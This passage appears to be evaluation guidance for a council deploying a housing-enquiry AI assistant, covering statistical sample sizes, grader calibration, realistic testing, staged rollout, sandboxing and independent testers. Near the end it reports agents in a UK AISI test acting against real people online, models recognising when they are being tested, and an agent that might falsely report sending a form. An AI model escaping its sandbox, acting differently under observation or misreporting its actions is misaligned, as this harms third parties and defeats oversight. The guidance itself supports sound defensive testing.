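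*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study then corrected the model's results on 65,704 pairs, assuming it was equally accurate throughout.

That assumption can fail when a team compares two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a grader that guesses at random and one for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Using one calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The council's grader has a high score of 0.87, but a new model in the assistant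 could make mistakes that the grader is worse at spotting.

The corrected rate covers all wrong answers, only some of which are harmful. A grader of harmful answers with the same specificity could not show on its own that the harmful rate is under 0.5%, because it would flag 3% of replies even if none were harmful. The practical solution is for officers to read all 100 flagged replies, which would take five hours at three minutes each. They would remove the false alarms, so the estimate would only need to allow for harmful replies that the grader missed.

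### How many tests without a failure

If an assistant gives a harmful answer in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The council wants an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% or more to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck:

*(1 − 0.005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.7*

Showing a failure rate under 0.5% with 95% confidence therefore takes 598 tests without a failure. Dividing three by the rate gives a close approximation, 600. The 200 prompts that IMDA suggests for a wider topic can reveal common faults, but 200 passes in a row would only show a failure rate under about 1.5% at the same confidence level.

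An officer who takes three minutes per reply can grade 598 replies in 30 hours, which fits within the 45 hours the council set aside for this risk. The grader with 0.90 sensitivity would miss a tenth of the harmful answers, so if officers check only the replies it flags, the council needs 665 tests without a confirmed failure.

A single failure means that 598 tests are no longer enough. The council can allow for some failures by planning a longer test:

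| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a rate under 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 598 |
| 1 | 947 |
| 2 | 1,258 |
| 3 | 1,549 |

An assistant that fails three of 1,500 tests has an observed failure rate of 0.2%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.52%, so it narrowly misses the 0.5% limit. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would have three or fewer failures in 1,500 tests almost 6% of the time.

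The council must choose a row of the table before testing. If it plans 598 tests, sees one failure and continues to 947, a bad assistant gets a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly accepting it above 5%. A good assistant is more likely to pass if the council plans a longer test from the start. One with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of completing 598 tests without a failure, but a 93% chance of having no more than three failures in 1,549. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this kind of calculation, known as power analysis, for deciding the number of test items.

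The council can save effort by testing only conversations about eligibility and deadlines, where the risk arises. Its limit is equivalent to failures in 1.25% of these conversations, and 239 of them without a failure would be enough. This works only if they make up 8,000 of the 20,000 conversations a month, as the council estimated.

Figures like these are worth checking, even in official guidance. A contributor from the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote in the AI Verify Foundation's report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, and IMDA repeats the figure in a footnote. But 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,100 prompts.

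### What counts as a separate test

All these calculations assume that the council samples cases at random from actual use and that the cases are independent. The council's random sample of real enquiries comes close to meeting these assumptions, but its fault-finding set does not, so no number of passes on that set gives a failure rate for ordinary conversations. Even the random sample came from people who phoned or wrote to the housing desk. Residents who use the assistant at midnight may ask different things, and the bound applies to them only to the extent that their enquiries resemble those in the sample.

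Tests that share an origin also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the council makes 600 tests by writing five versions of each of 120 enquiries. If the assistant misunderstands the policy behind one enquiry, it will probably fail several versions together. A common estimate of the effective number of tests is

*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

where *m* is the number of versions per enquiry and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 600 tests are worth only about 200. Passing all of them would show a rate under 1.5%, three times the council's limit.

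When there are some failures, the council can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole enquiries with all their versions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this method with its 82 papers, drawing papers at random 10,000 times rather than individual pairs. The method doesn't work if there are no failures, because every resample also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. In that case, the council should use the formula above or count 120 tests.

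### Running the same test again

Repeated runs of one question are an extreme case of related tests. The council learns more about the overall failure rate from 598 different enquiries run once than from 75 enquiries run eight times. But only repeated runs show whether residents who ask the same question reliably get the same answer.

A system that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all of eight independent runs. Researchers call this measure pass^8. Pass@8 is the chance of at least one success in eight runs, which here is above 99.99%. A supplier that reported pass@8 could advertise a nearly perfect score for an assistant that misleads one resident in ten. If the 90% is instead an average over many questions, and the assistant always fails the same tenth of them, pass^8 is also 90%.

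Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this and other aspects of reliability for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. The team at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks, with five runs of each. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Their 12 measures fall into four groups, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores, where 1 is best:

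| Group | What it measures | Selected scores across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost | Same outcome: 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives technical faults, changed formats and rephrased instructions | Faults: 0.81–1.00; rephrasing: 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | Separating them: 0.54–0.75 |
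| Safety | How often the agent breaks set constraints, and how severe the violations are | Tasks without a violation: 0.67–0.99 |

The score for getting the same outcome on repeated runs of a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. These scores are then averaged over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so figures from before the correction aren't comparable with later ones.

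Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The difference between the two ranges depends partly on how they built the reliability scale. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes because repeatedly failing the same tasks counts as consistent. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective and that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks. They also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark.

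The individual measures are more useful to the council than the average. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for separating its successes from its failures, where chance would score 0.5. The council should not rely on the assistant's confidence to decide when to hand over unless the council's tests show that this works. The agents also coped better with broken tools than with rephrased instructions, which is a reason to spend test time on the different ways residents phrase their requests.

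The council could run each of its most important deadline questions eight times. Eight passes on a question would only rule out a failure rate above 31%, at 95% confidence, so they would not prove that the answer is dependable. But even one failure would show the team which question to investigate.

### Results by group

The assistant can pass overall and still work badly for one group of residents. IMDA recommends breaking results down by topic, demographic group, prompt format and pattern of interaction, but each group contains far fewer tests than the whole. If 10% of 1,500 tests come from people writing in a second language and all 150 pass, the council has shown only that the assistant's failure rate for this group is under about 2%, four times the overall limit.

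To show a failure rate under 0.5% for each of five groups, the council would need 598 tests in each group, all without a failure, or nearly 3,000 in total. For a small group, it could instead accept a limit of 2%, which takes 149 tests without a failure, and record why. It will usually have to collect extra cases from small groups. It must then weight each group by its real share of enquiries when calculating the overall rate, so that the extra cases don't distort the result.

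Comparing enough groups will also turn up differences that are due only to chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The council should name the groups it cares about before testing, and treat a surprising result in any other group as a reason to collect more cases.

A difference in scores between groups may come from the grader. A grader that is less accurate on replies in simple English could make the assistant look worse for people who are still learning the language. The officers should therefore include each main group in the calibration and compare the grader's sensitivity and specificity across groups.

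### Severe and trivial errors

Suppose version A of the assistant makes 40 trivial errors in 2,000 conversations, such as a clumsy greeting, and no harmful ones. Version B makes ten trivial errors and gives five residents a deadline that is too late. B looks better on total errors, with 15 against 40, and still looks better if the council counts each harmful error as five trivial ones, with a score of 35 against 40. A weight above six would reverse the order, but losing a home because of a missed deadline isn't equivalent to any number of clumsy greetings.

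Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. But their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because it multiplies how often violations occur by how severe they are. One agent in Princeton University's tracker has a safety score of 0.97 even though it broke a constraint in about 6% of tasks.

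The council should report harmful errors, other wrong answers and matters of style separately, each with its own limit, and never let a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. Officers should read every harmful failure in full, even if the assistant passes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside averages. For the council, the worst outcome might be a single reply telling a family with a valid claim not to apply.

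The assistant must also meet a separate requirement of missing no emergencies in testing. Even if 100 emergency cases were a random sample of real ones, passing them all would only show that the assistant misses fewer than about 3%. Testers wrote many of the cases, so the sample isn't random and the true rate could be higher. The council should therefore display the emergency number to every resident, whatever they type.

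## Testing under realistic operating conditions

The council's sample sizes are of little value unless its tests resemble real use. If an officer carefully types 598 questions, one at a time, and the assistant passes them, the council has learned only how the assistant handles careful questions on a lightly loaded system. Residents will leave out facts, supply half of them an hour later, and all write in on the same morning, when a rent letter arrives.

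### What has to match

| Condition | A mismatch that flatters the assistant | How the council can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full sentences containing every relevant fact | Compare test messages with real ones, using the procedure below |
| Length of conversation | One question and one reply | Count the messages in real exchanges, then test at the usual length and at the longest |
| Users' skill and language | Testers who know the policy and write fluent English | Record who the testers are, and recruit people who resemble residents |
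| Load | One conversation at a time | Replay the busiest hour at its real speed |
| Connected data and tools | A tidy copy of the policy pages | Compare page versions, search settings, filters and time limits with the live system, item by item |
| Time pressure | Testers with a free afternoon | Have testers use a phone and finish within a few minutes |
| Staff who act on outputs | A project team waiting for each hand-over | Send test hand-overs to the officers on shift, among their ordinary work |

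Some faults appear only under certain conditions. For example, one of the council's operating limits requires the assistant to hand over after two questions without a clear reply. A single-message test never reaches that point, so no number of such tests can show whether the assistant follows the rule.

Load affects people as well as software, so a load test that covers only the software can pass while residents queue for an officer. The assistant averages about 27 conversations an hour. If the council posts a letter to 6,000 tenants and a tenth of them open the assistant within two hours, that rises to 300 an hour. The supplier can show that the software handles this load. But if 5% of those residents need an officer and each hand-over takes 12 minutes, 15 people an hour join a queue that two officers clear at ten an hour. After two hours about ten residents are waiting, and one of them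 may have bailiffs at the door.

### Comparing test inputs with live inputs

Before launch, the closest thing to live input is the housing desk's emails and calls. Later the council can use conversations from a pilot, and then from the full service. The comparison works the same way each time:

1. Draw a random sample of real enquiries that covers every hour of the day and at least a full month. Remove personal details.
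2. Draw a random sample from the test set that is meant to represent ordinary use. Leave out the fault-finding set, which should differ from real use.
3. Label both samples for the same features, such as topic, length, missing facts, fluency and whether any policy page answers the question.
4. Compare the shares. Half the sum of the differences is the share of test cases that would have to change category for the two to match.
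5. Mix 50 messages from each sample and ask an officer who has never seen the test set to sort them. About 50 correct out of 100 is guesswork. More than 60 means that something still gives the test messages away.
6. Add cases where the test set is thin, then recalculate the overall result using the live shares.

Suppose the council compares topics and finds the following (invented) figures for 1,000 test cases:

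| Topic | Share of tests | Share of live enquiries | Wrong answers in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| Deadlines | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| Progress of a claim | 5% | 30% | 12% |
| Documents to send | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The differences add up to 60 percentage points, so 30% of the test cases would have to change topic to match the live shares. The assistant gave wrong answers in 2.8% of the tests. Weighting the results by the live shares raises the estimate to about 5.2%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Most of the increase comes from questions about the progress of a claim, where the 12% error rate is based on only six failures in 50 cases. The council should collect more of those cases before it trusts either figure.

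### Checking the parts as well as the final answer

Realistic tests are good at revealing problems but often don't show where in the system the problem lies. One application in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, illustrates how to locate a problem. The application reads a patient's medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up checks under an established medical guideline.

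The hospital first compared the facts and recommendation in the final output with what a medical expert had written down as correct. The testing firm Softserve then added two checks. It compared the facts the language model had extracted with the expert's version. It also ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to one recommendation, and compared the result with the application's recommendation. Both checks used ordinary scripts, so they didn't rely on another language model to evaluate the results.

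| Extracted facts | Recommendation follows from those facts | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | No fault found |
| Right | No | The step that applies the guideline |
| Wrong | Yes | The extraction step |
| Wrong | No | Both steps |

A single quality score would lump the last three rows together and could hide a fault completely. Under an invented guideline, patients return after five years if they had one or two polyps, and after three years if they had more. A report lists four polyps and the application extracts three, so the recommendation is still right. The next patient has three polyps, but the application extracts two, and that patient waits two years too long. Checking the extracted facts would have caught the problem with the first patient.

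The pilot's organisers didn't collect test results, so nobody outside the hospital knows how many faults the extra checks found. The Foundation recommends this approach mainly for high-stakes uses, since it takes more work. It also requires a detailed record of what happens inside the application, which testers could not get in four of the 17 pilot cases.

The council can test the search, writing and hand-over parts of its own assistant separately. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test answers are wrong. A tester repeats those 60 questions, this time giving the model the correct policy page by hand, and 42 of the answers come out right. Search is the likely cause of those 42 errors, so paying for a better model would mostly waste money. The council's contract should let it see which pages the assistant retrieved for each reply.

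### Stages from artificial to real

The safest tests are the least realistic, so the council should add realism in stages, starting each stage only if the results of the previous one justify it. The conditions in the last column are invented.

| Stage | What it is best placed to reveal | What it risks | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Which part causes a fault | Sound parts can still fail together | Search finds the right page for 95% of the enquiries that have one |
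| Whole-system tests | Whether the parts work together on known questions | The team tests only what it thought of | No missed emergencies; harmful answers within the limit |
| Simulated users | How long conversations go wrong, in large numbers | False confidence, because simulated users are too cooperative | Officers have read the failed conversations, and the team has fixed the faults |
| Staging copy | Faults in connections, such as the hand-over queue, clock and logs | Leaks of copied personal data; test alarms that reach real staff | All 100 test hand-overs arrive with the full conversation, at the load of the busiest hour |
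| Silent running | How the assistant answers today's enquiries, before anyone relies on it | Privacy; an emergency flagged in a log that nobody reads | 598 first replies without a harmful one |
| Limited pilot | What residents do with the answers | Harm to a few residents | At most one harmful answer in 1,000 conversations; no missed emergencies |
| Wider release | Rare events and effects on the whole service | Harm to many residents | Results stay within the limits at each increase |

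A staging copy is a duplicate of the live system that no resident can reach. In at least two cases in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, the deployer let the testers work in a staging copy. The copy must use the same versions and settings as the live system. However, teams often run it on a smaller server, in which case its speed under load shows little about how fast the live system would be.

In **silent running**, also known as shadow testing, the assistant drafts a reply to each email that reaches the housing desk, but only the testers see it. Officers answer the resident as usual. If another officer grades both replies without knowing which is which, the council also learns how often its own staff give harmful answers, which it needs to judge its 0.5% limit. Somebody must check the drafts for emergencies as they arrive, because it would be indefensible to find out a week later that the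 assistant had flagged an eviction while the email sat unread.

Silent running can test only the first reply, because no resident is there to answer if the assistant asks about income. Developers face the same limit when they replay old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write a replacement. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and forecast how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur after release. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered the forecasts in advance.

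The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were around tenfold. Much of the error, especially in the worst cases, came from imperfect copies of the surrounding system, such as web search. Changes in what users typed contributed less. This gives the council a strong reason to use exactly the same search settings and policy pages in its replays as in live use.

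OpenAI also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent company data, but the results were still informative. A council with few records could reasonably start with a neighbouring council's enquiries and replace them as it receives its own.

The council could pilot the assistant by offering it to a random 5% of website visitors during office hours, which would produce about 1,000 conversations in a month. Officers would need a little over two hours a day to read them all, at three minutes each. If an answer was harmful, they could then phone the resident before a deadline passes. Random selection matters because volunteers are likely to be more confident with computers than the average resident.

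The limit of one harmful answer in 1,000 comes from the earlier calculation that one failure in 947 tests shows a rate under 0.5%. The limit is strict, since an assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would meet it only about 74% of the time, so the council should decide beforehand whether it can afford a longer pilot. It should also telephone perhaps 100 of the residents two weeks later and ask what they did next. These calls can reveal faults that transcript graders would not see, such as a resident sending the form to the wrong office despite receiving a correct answer.

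The council could widen the release in stages, from 5% of visitors to 25% and then to everyone, because the pilot can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the pilot, but an 86% chance of appearing in a full month of 20,000 conversations. Opening the assistant at night is a separate step, even at 5% of visitors, because no officer is there to take over. Live monitoring continues after the last increase.

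### NIST's three levels of testing

NIST has tried both artificial and more realistic tests on the same applications. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, and giving factual travel information. Each stood in for a more serious risk. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

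Testing took place at three levels. In model testing, the application received a fixed list of three to eight prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules, either by releasing what it should withhold or by withholding what it should release. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task for as long as they liked. Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues in all. NIST (2025) combined the labels and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published three examples:

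| | Travel application | Television application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing, annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The columns aren't comparable because each describes a different application and task, but the level of testing that gave the worst score was different in each. Fixed prompts alone would have made the travel application look almost free of risk, and field testing alone would have made the meal application look fairly safe, although it did badly on a list of eight prompts that included a nut allergy and a guest with coeliac disease. The council would do well to adopt the rule used in all three examples, which sets the overall score to the worst of the three levels so that a good result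 at one level can't cancel out a bad one at another.

Users and annotators also disagreed about risk. Users of the meal application saw less than the annotators did, and users of the television application saw more. Residents' satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for an officer's check of the facts, and that check won't show whether residents trusted the answer. In 111 of one set of 741 verdicts, annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

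These three examples come from a small pilot, so they don't establish which level finds the most faults in general. The field tests were also only partly real, because participants were asked to suppose that they wanted to plan a trip or a meal. NIST calls this setting "pseudo-real world conditions". The council's equivalent would be paying residents to act out a housing problem, which is more realistic than a simulated user but less realistic than a pilot. NIST followed its pilot with a planning manual for evaluations of this kind in September 2026.

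### Developmental and operational testing

US defence guidance makes a similar distinction. Developmental testing helps engineers find faults and checks whether a system meets its specification. It usually takes place under controlled conditions, with specialists operating the system. Operational testing establishes whether ordinary users can do their job with the system. Federal law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat.

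For major weapons programmes, the law does not allow full-scale production before operational testing is complete. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing. The contractor's employees may not take part in the testing unless they would also support the system in combat.

The council can apply the same distinction without the military apparatus. The supplier's tests on the staging copy are developmental, however good they are. An operational test needs unbriefed residents, officers with only the training that all officers will get, and no supplier engineers in the room. It may find faults outside the software. For example, if the alert for an emergency hand-over looks like every other notification on an officer's screen, the resident will wait even if the assistant works correctly.

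### Real-world testing under EU law

A pilot experiments on people who have real problems, and EU law regulates some such tests. Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers providers who want to test a system for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III on real people before launch, outside an official regulatory sandbox (a testing scheme that authorities supervise). The main conditions are:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and obtains its approval. Thirty days without an answer count as approval, unless national law rules that out.
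- The provider registers the test and has either an establishment or a legal representative in the EU.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.
- Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the provider to delete their data. A narrow exception to consent exists for law enforcement.
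- People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability receive appropriate protection.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can reverse or disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- The provider reports serious incidents, and fixes the problem at once or else suspends or ends the test.

These rules would probably apply to the council's assistant only if it began to assess eligibility, and the conditions on reversibility and consent would then be difficult to meet. Officers can reverse a wrong assessment, but a resident who has read it may already have given up, so an officer should confirm every negative result before the resident sees it. Requiring consent would leave too few of the people most at risk in the pilot, because someone facing eviction tonight is unlikely to read a consent form. The council would have to test how well the assistant works for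 them in some other way.

### Test environments for agents

Because an AI agent can send messages or change records, a realistic test can do real damage. Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, which UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.)

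If the council later lets its assistant submit applications for residents, the sandbox would need a copy of the application system filled with invented households, a mail server that accepts messages but doesn't deliver them, and the delays and error messages of the real system. Testers should grade the resulting records as well as what the assistant tells the resident, because it might report that it has sent the form when the database contains no application. After each run, a script would restore the original records so that the next run starts from the same point.

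When the real tools are too risky to connect, another language model can imitate their responses. OpenAI did this with 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents. It measured realism by testing whether a program could tell simulated runs from real ones. A score of 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. The simulated runs scored 11.6% at first, and 49.5% once the imitating model had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some outside sources.

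Realism without containment can be dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its intended bounds. In four other incidents, which Anthropic has analysed, the instructions told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither organisation was testing anything like a housing assistant, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The precautions are still cheap enough for any team to adopt:

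1. Block all outside connections by default, and have someone justify each exception in writing.
2. Before the first run, try to reach the internet and the live systems from inside the sandbox. A sentence in the prompt isolates nothing.
3. Use invented accounts and passwords that would be worthless elsewhere.
4. Have a person complete the task by the intended route, to prove that it is possible.
5. State which systems and actions are out of bounds, but don't rely on the agent to obey.
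6. Watch the runs as they happen, with a way to stop them.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its evaluations before resuming most testing around the start of October.

### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often recognise that they may be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that its Mythos model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts. Testers can look for such thoughts in a model's written reasoning, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Using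 a staged test to predict live behaviour assumes that the system behaves the same way in both settings, and that assumption is weaker when the model can tell them apart.

Safety tests can make a model look worse than it is in live use, as well as better if it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable live situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gaps between test and live results were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A council can't correct a staged score by subtracting a few points, since it doesn't know whether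 the score is too high or too low.

Tests are much more realistic when they use real enquiries. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests made up mostly of synthetic examples. Replays can't cover every situation, though, and Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent behaviour in deployment is an open research problem. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release remains necessary, but that control should depend more on staged deployment and evidence from live use.

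To measure the gap between staged tests and real use, the council can have the same officers grade a sample of staged conversations and a sample from the pilot, then adjust both results to the same mix of topics. If the assistant gives wrong answers in 1% of the staged conversations and 3% of the pilot ones, the council should use the 3% figure when it decides about wider release, and find out why the staged tests underestimated the error rate. If emergencies make up one conversation in 200, a pilot of 1,000 will contain about five, too few to show that the assistant handles them reliably. The council will have to rely mainly on staged tests for emergencies, so it should write those tests in residents' own words and scatter them among ordinary enquiries.

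## Getting independent input

The council has to rely mainly on staged tests to judge how the system handles emergencies, so it matters a lot who writes and marks those tests. So far, the project team and a few housing officers have done this. Official guidance asks for independent input as well, but "independent" can mean that testers didn't build the system, that they have nothing to gain from the result, or that they know something the team doesn't. A person can be independent in one of these senses but not the others.

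### What each kind of independence catches

Testers who did not build the system catch mistakes that its developers put into both the system and its tests. Suppose a developer reads "21 days" on a policy page as 21 working days. The developer writes this misreading into the assistant's instructions and the expected answers, so every deadline test passes. A colleague who worked out the answers from the policy page alone would find the error on the first deadline test.

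Assessors with no stake in the result catch lenient judgements. If a reply gives the right deadline but adds that the resident "should be fine", somebody has to decide whether that counts as predicting the outcome of the claim. A project manager who has promised councillors a launch in March will be tempted to pass the reply, or to repeat a failed test until it passes. Housing officers who expect the assistant to replace them may want it to fail.

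People with knowledge the team lacks catch missing cases and wrong expected answers. A domestic abuse worker might point out that a violent partner may read the resident's phone, so an emergency reply that stays on the screen could be dangerous. Even honest testers with no stake in the result would miss that case if none of them knew about the problem. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit, similarly argues that specialists in biology and cybersecurity can spot routes to harm that AI researchers may miss.

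Criterion 91 of the Australian standard requires agencies to mitigate bias in testing. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests giving testers and developers some independence from each other, having peers review the work, and choosing test subjects who took no part in development. Residents who helped design the assistant already know how to phrase a question for it, so the council needs different residents for its user tests.

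The AI Verify Foundation went further in its pilot by allowing only outside firms to test applications. That guarantees the tester is separate from the deployer, but some deployers picked their own testers, and a testing firm may know nothing about hospitals or airports.

### Levels of independence and what they cost

| Who tests | Cost and delay | When it is enough | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
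| A colleague outside the project | One or two days of work, within a week | An internal tool whose users check every output | The colleague may share the team's manager and assumptions |
| A separate team in the same organisation, such as internal audit | One or two weeks of work, at a month's notice | A public service whose errors are easy to notice and undo | The organisation still wants its project to succeed |
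| A similar organisation, such as a neighbouring council | About a week of work, perhaps repaid in kind; a month or two to arrange | Errors can cost people money, and judging them takes knowledge of the field | Neighbours may go easy on each other |
| A paid testing firm | 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, plus time to agree a contract | Errors can cause serious harm, or the team lacks a skill such as adversarial testing | The firm may hope for more work |
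| An accredited outside body | At least as much as a testing firm, probably with a longer wait | The law requires it, or the system decides matters such as eligibility | The accreditation may cover only part of what needs testing |

The figures for a testing firm were typical of the pilot and include both the deployer's staff time and the tester's. The other figures are rough estimates. At an invented rate of £100 an hour, the whole exercise would cost £5,000 to £10,000.

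Audits of the companies that build the most advanced models cost much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for these companies and loosely estimates that even the lowest costs $300,000 to $600,000. The council isn't buying anything on that scale, but the limits of the lowest level are still relevant to it. Auditors at that level largely take the company's statements at face value, so they can't detect deliberate concealment or a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do.

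The labels can also mislead a buyer because sources define them differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls in-house evaluation first-party, contracted evaluation second-party and independent evaluation third-party. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "third-party" for firms that sell assurance to customers, whose work would count as second-party under *FLARE-AI*'s definitions. If a supplier advertises third-party testing, the council should ask who chose the tester and who paid.

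### Whether independent testers find more faults

There is little direct evidence on how many more faults independent testers find. *FLARE-AI* describes an independent audit that complemented a platform's own evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. Neither compares inside and outside testers who spent the same time on the same system. The Singapore pilot provides no comparison either, because its organisers did not collect results. The case for independence therefore rests mainly on the reasons above, which are good ones, but nobody can say how many extra faults a council should expect to find by paying for independent testing.

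The council can make its own estimate. Suppose its team and an outside firm test the same version without sharing results. The team finds 24 separate faults and the firm finds 15, of which nine are the same. Together they have found 30. A standard estimate of the total is

*24 × 15 / 9 = 40*

so about ten faults probably remain. The estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that one group's findings don't affect the other's. In practice, both groups tend to find the obvious faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

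The firm found six more faults in this example, but a second team of insiders might also have found some just by spending more hours on testing. If the council wants to know what independence itself contributed, it should give another inside tester the same number of hours as the firm.

### What an outside tester needs to see

| Access | What it lets the tester establish | What the tester can't conclude without it |
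|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often replies to the test questions are wrong | Anything about how the system actually behaves |
| Internal traces, such as the pages retrieved | Which part of the system caused a fault | That a correct answer came from the right page |
| System instructions | Which rules the assistant has | That nobody pasted test answers into the instructions |
| Data, such as policy pages and anonymised enquiries | Whether expected answers are current and test questions typical | That the failure rate applies to real residents |
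| Staff | What happens after a hand-over | That anybody responds to a flagged emergency |

The council can offer all of this if its supplier cooperates, but it can't offer the model's training data or weights (the numbers the model learned in training). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this "grey-box" access and considers it typical of organisations that deploy somebody else's model. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term for limited access to the model's internals, which the council lacks. A contract should therefore list what a tester will receive and avoid the term.

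Confidentiality and privacy rules in the pilot limited some testers' access to the test data, the system instructions and even the application itself. Testers of four applications had trouble getting time with subject experts, and three applications gave results that testers could not easily repeat. Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. Remote access to the application or anonymised records avoided this problem. Testers benefited when they could see how an application worked internally. For example, the testing firm Advai refined its attacks on a scam-checking service once it knew how each step passed work to the next.

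How much access is worth pushing for depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, the number of queries allowed and how much of the audited model the networks could see.

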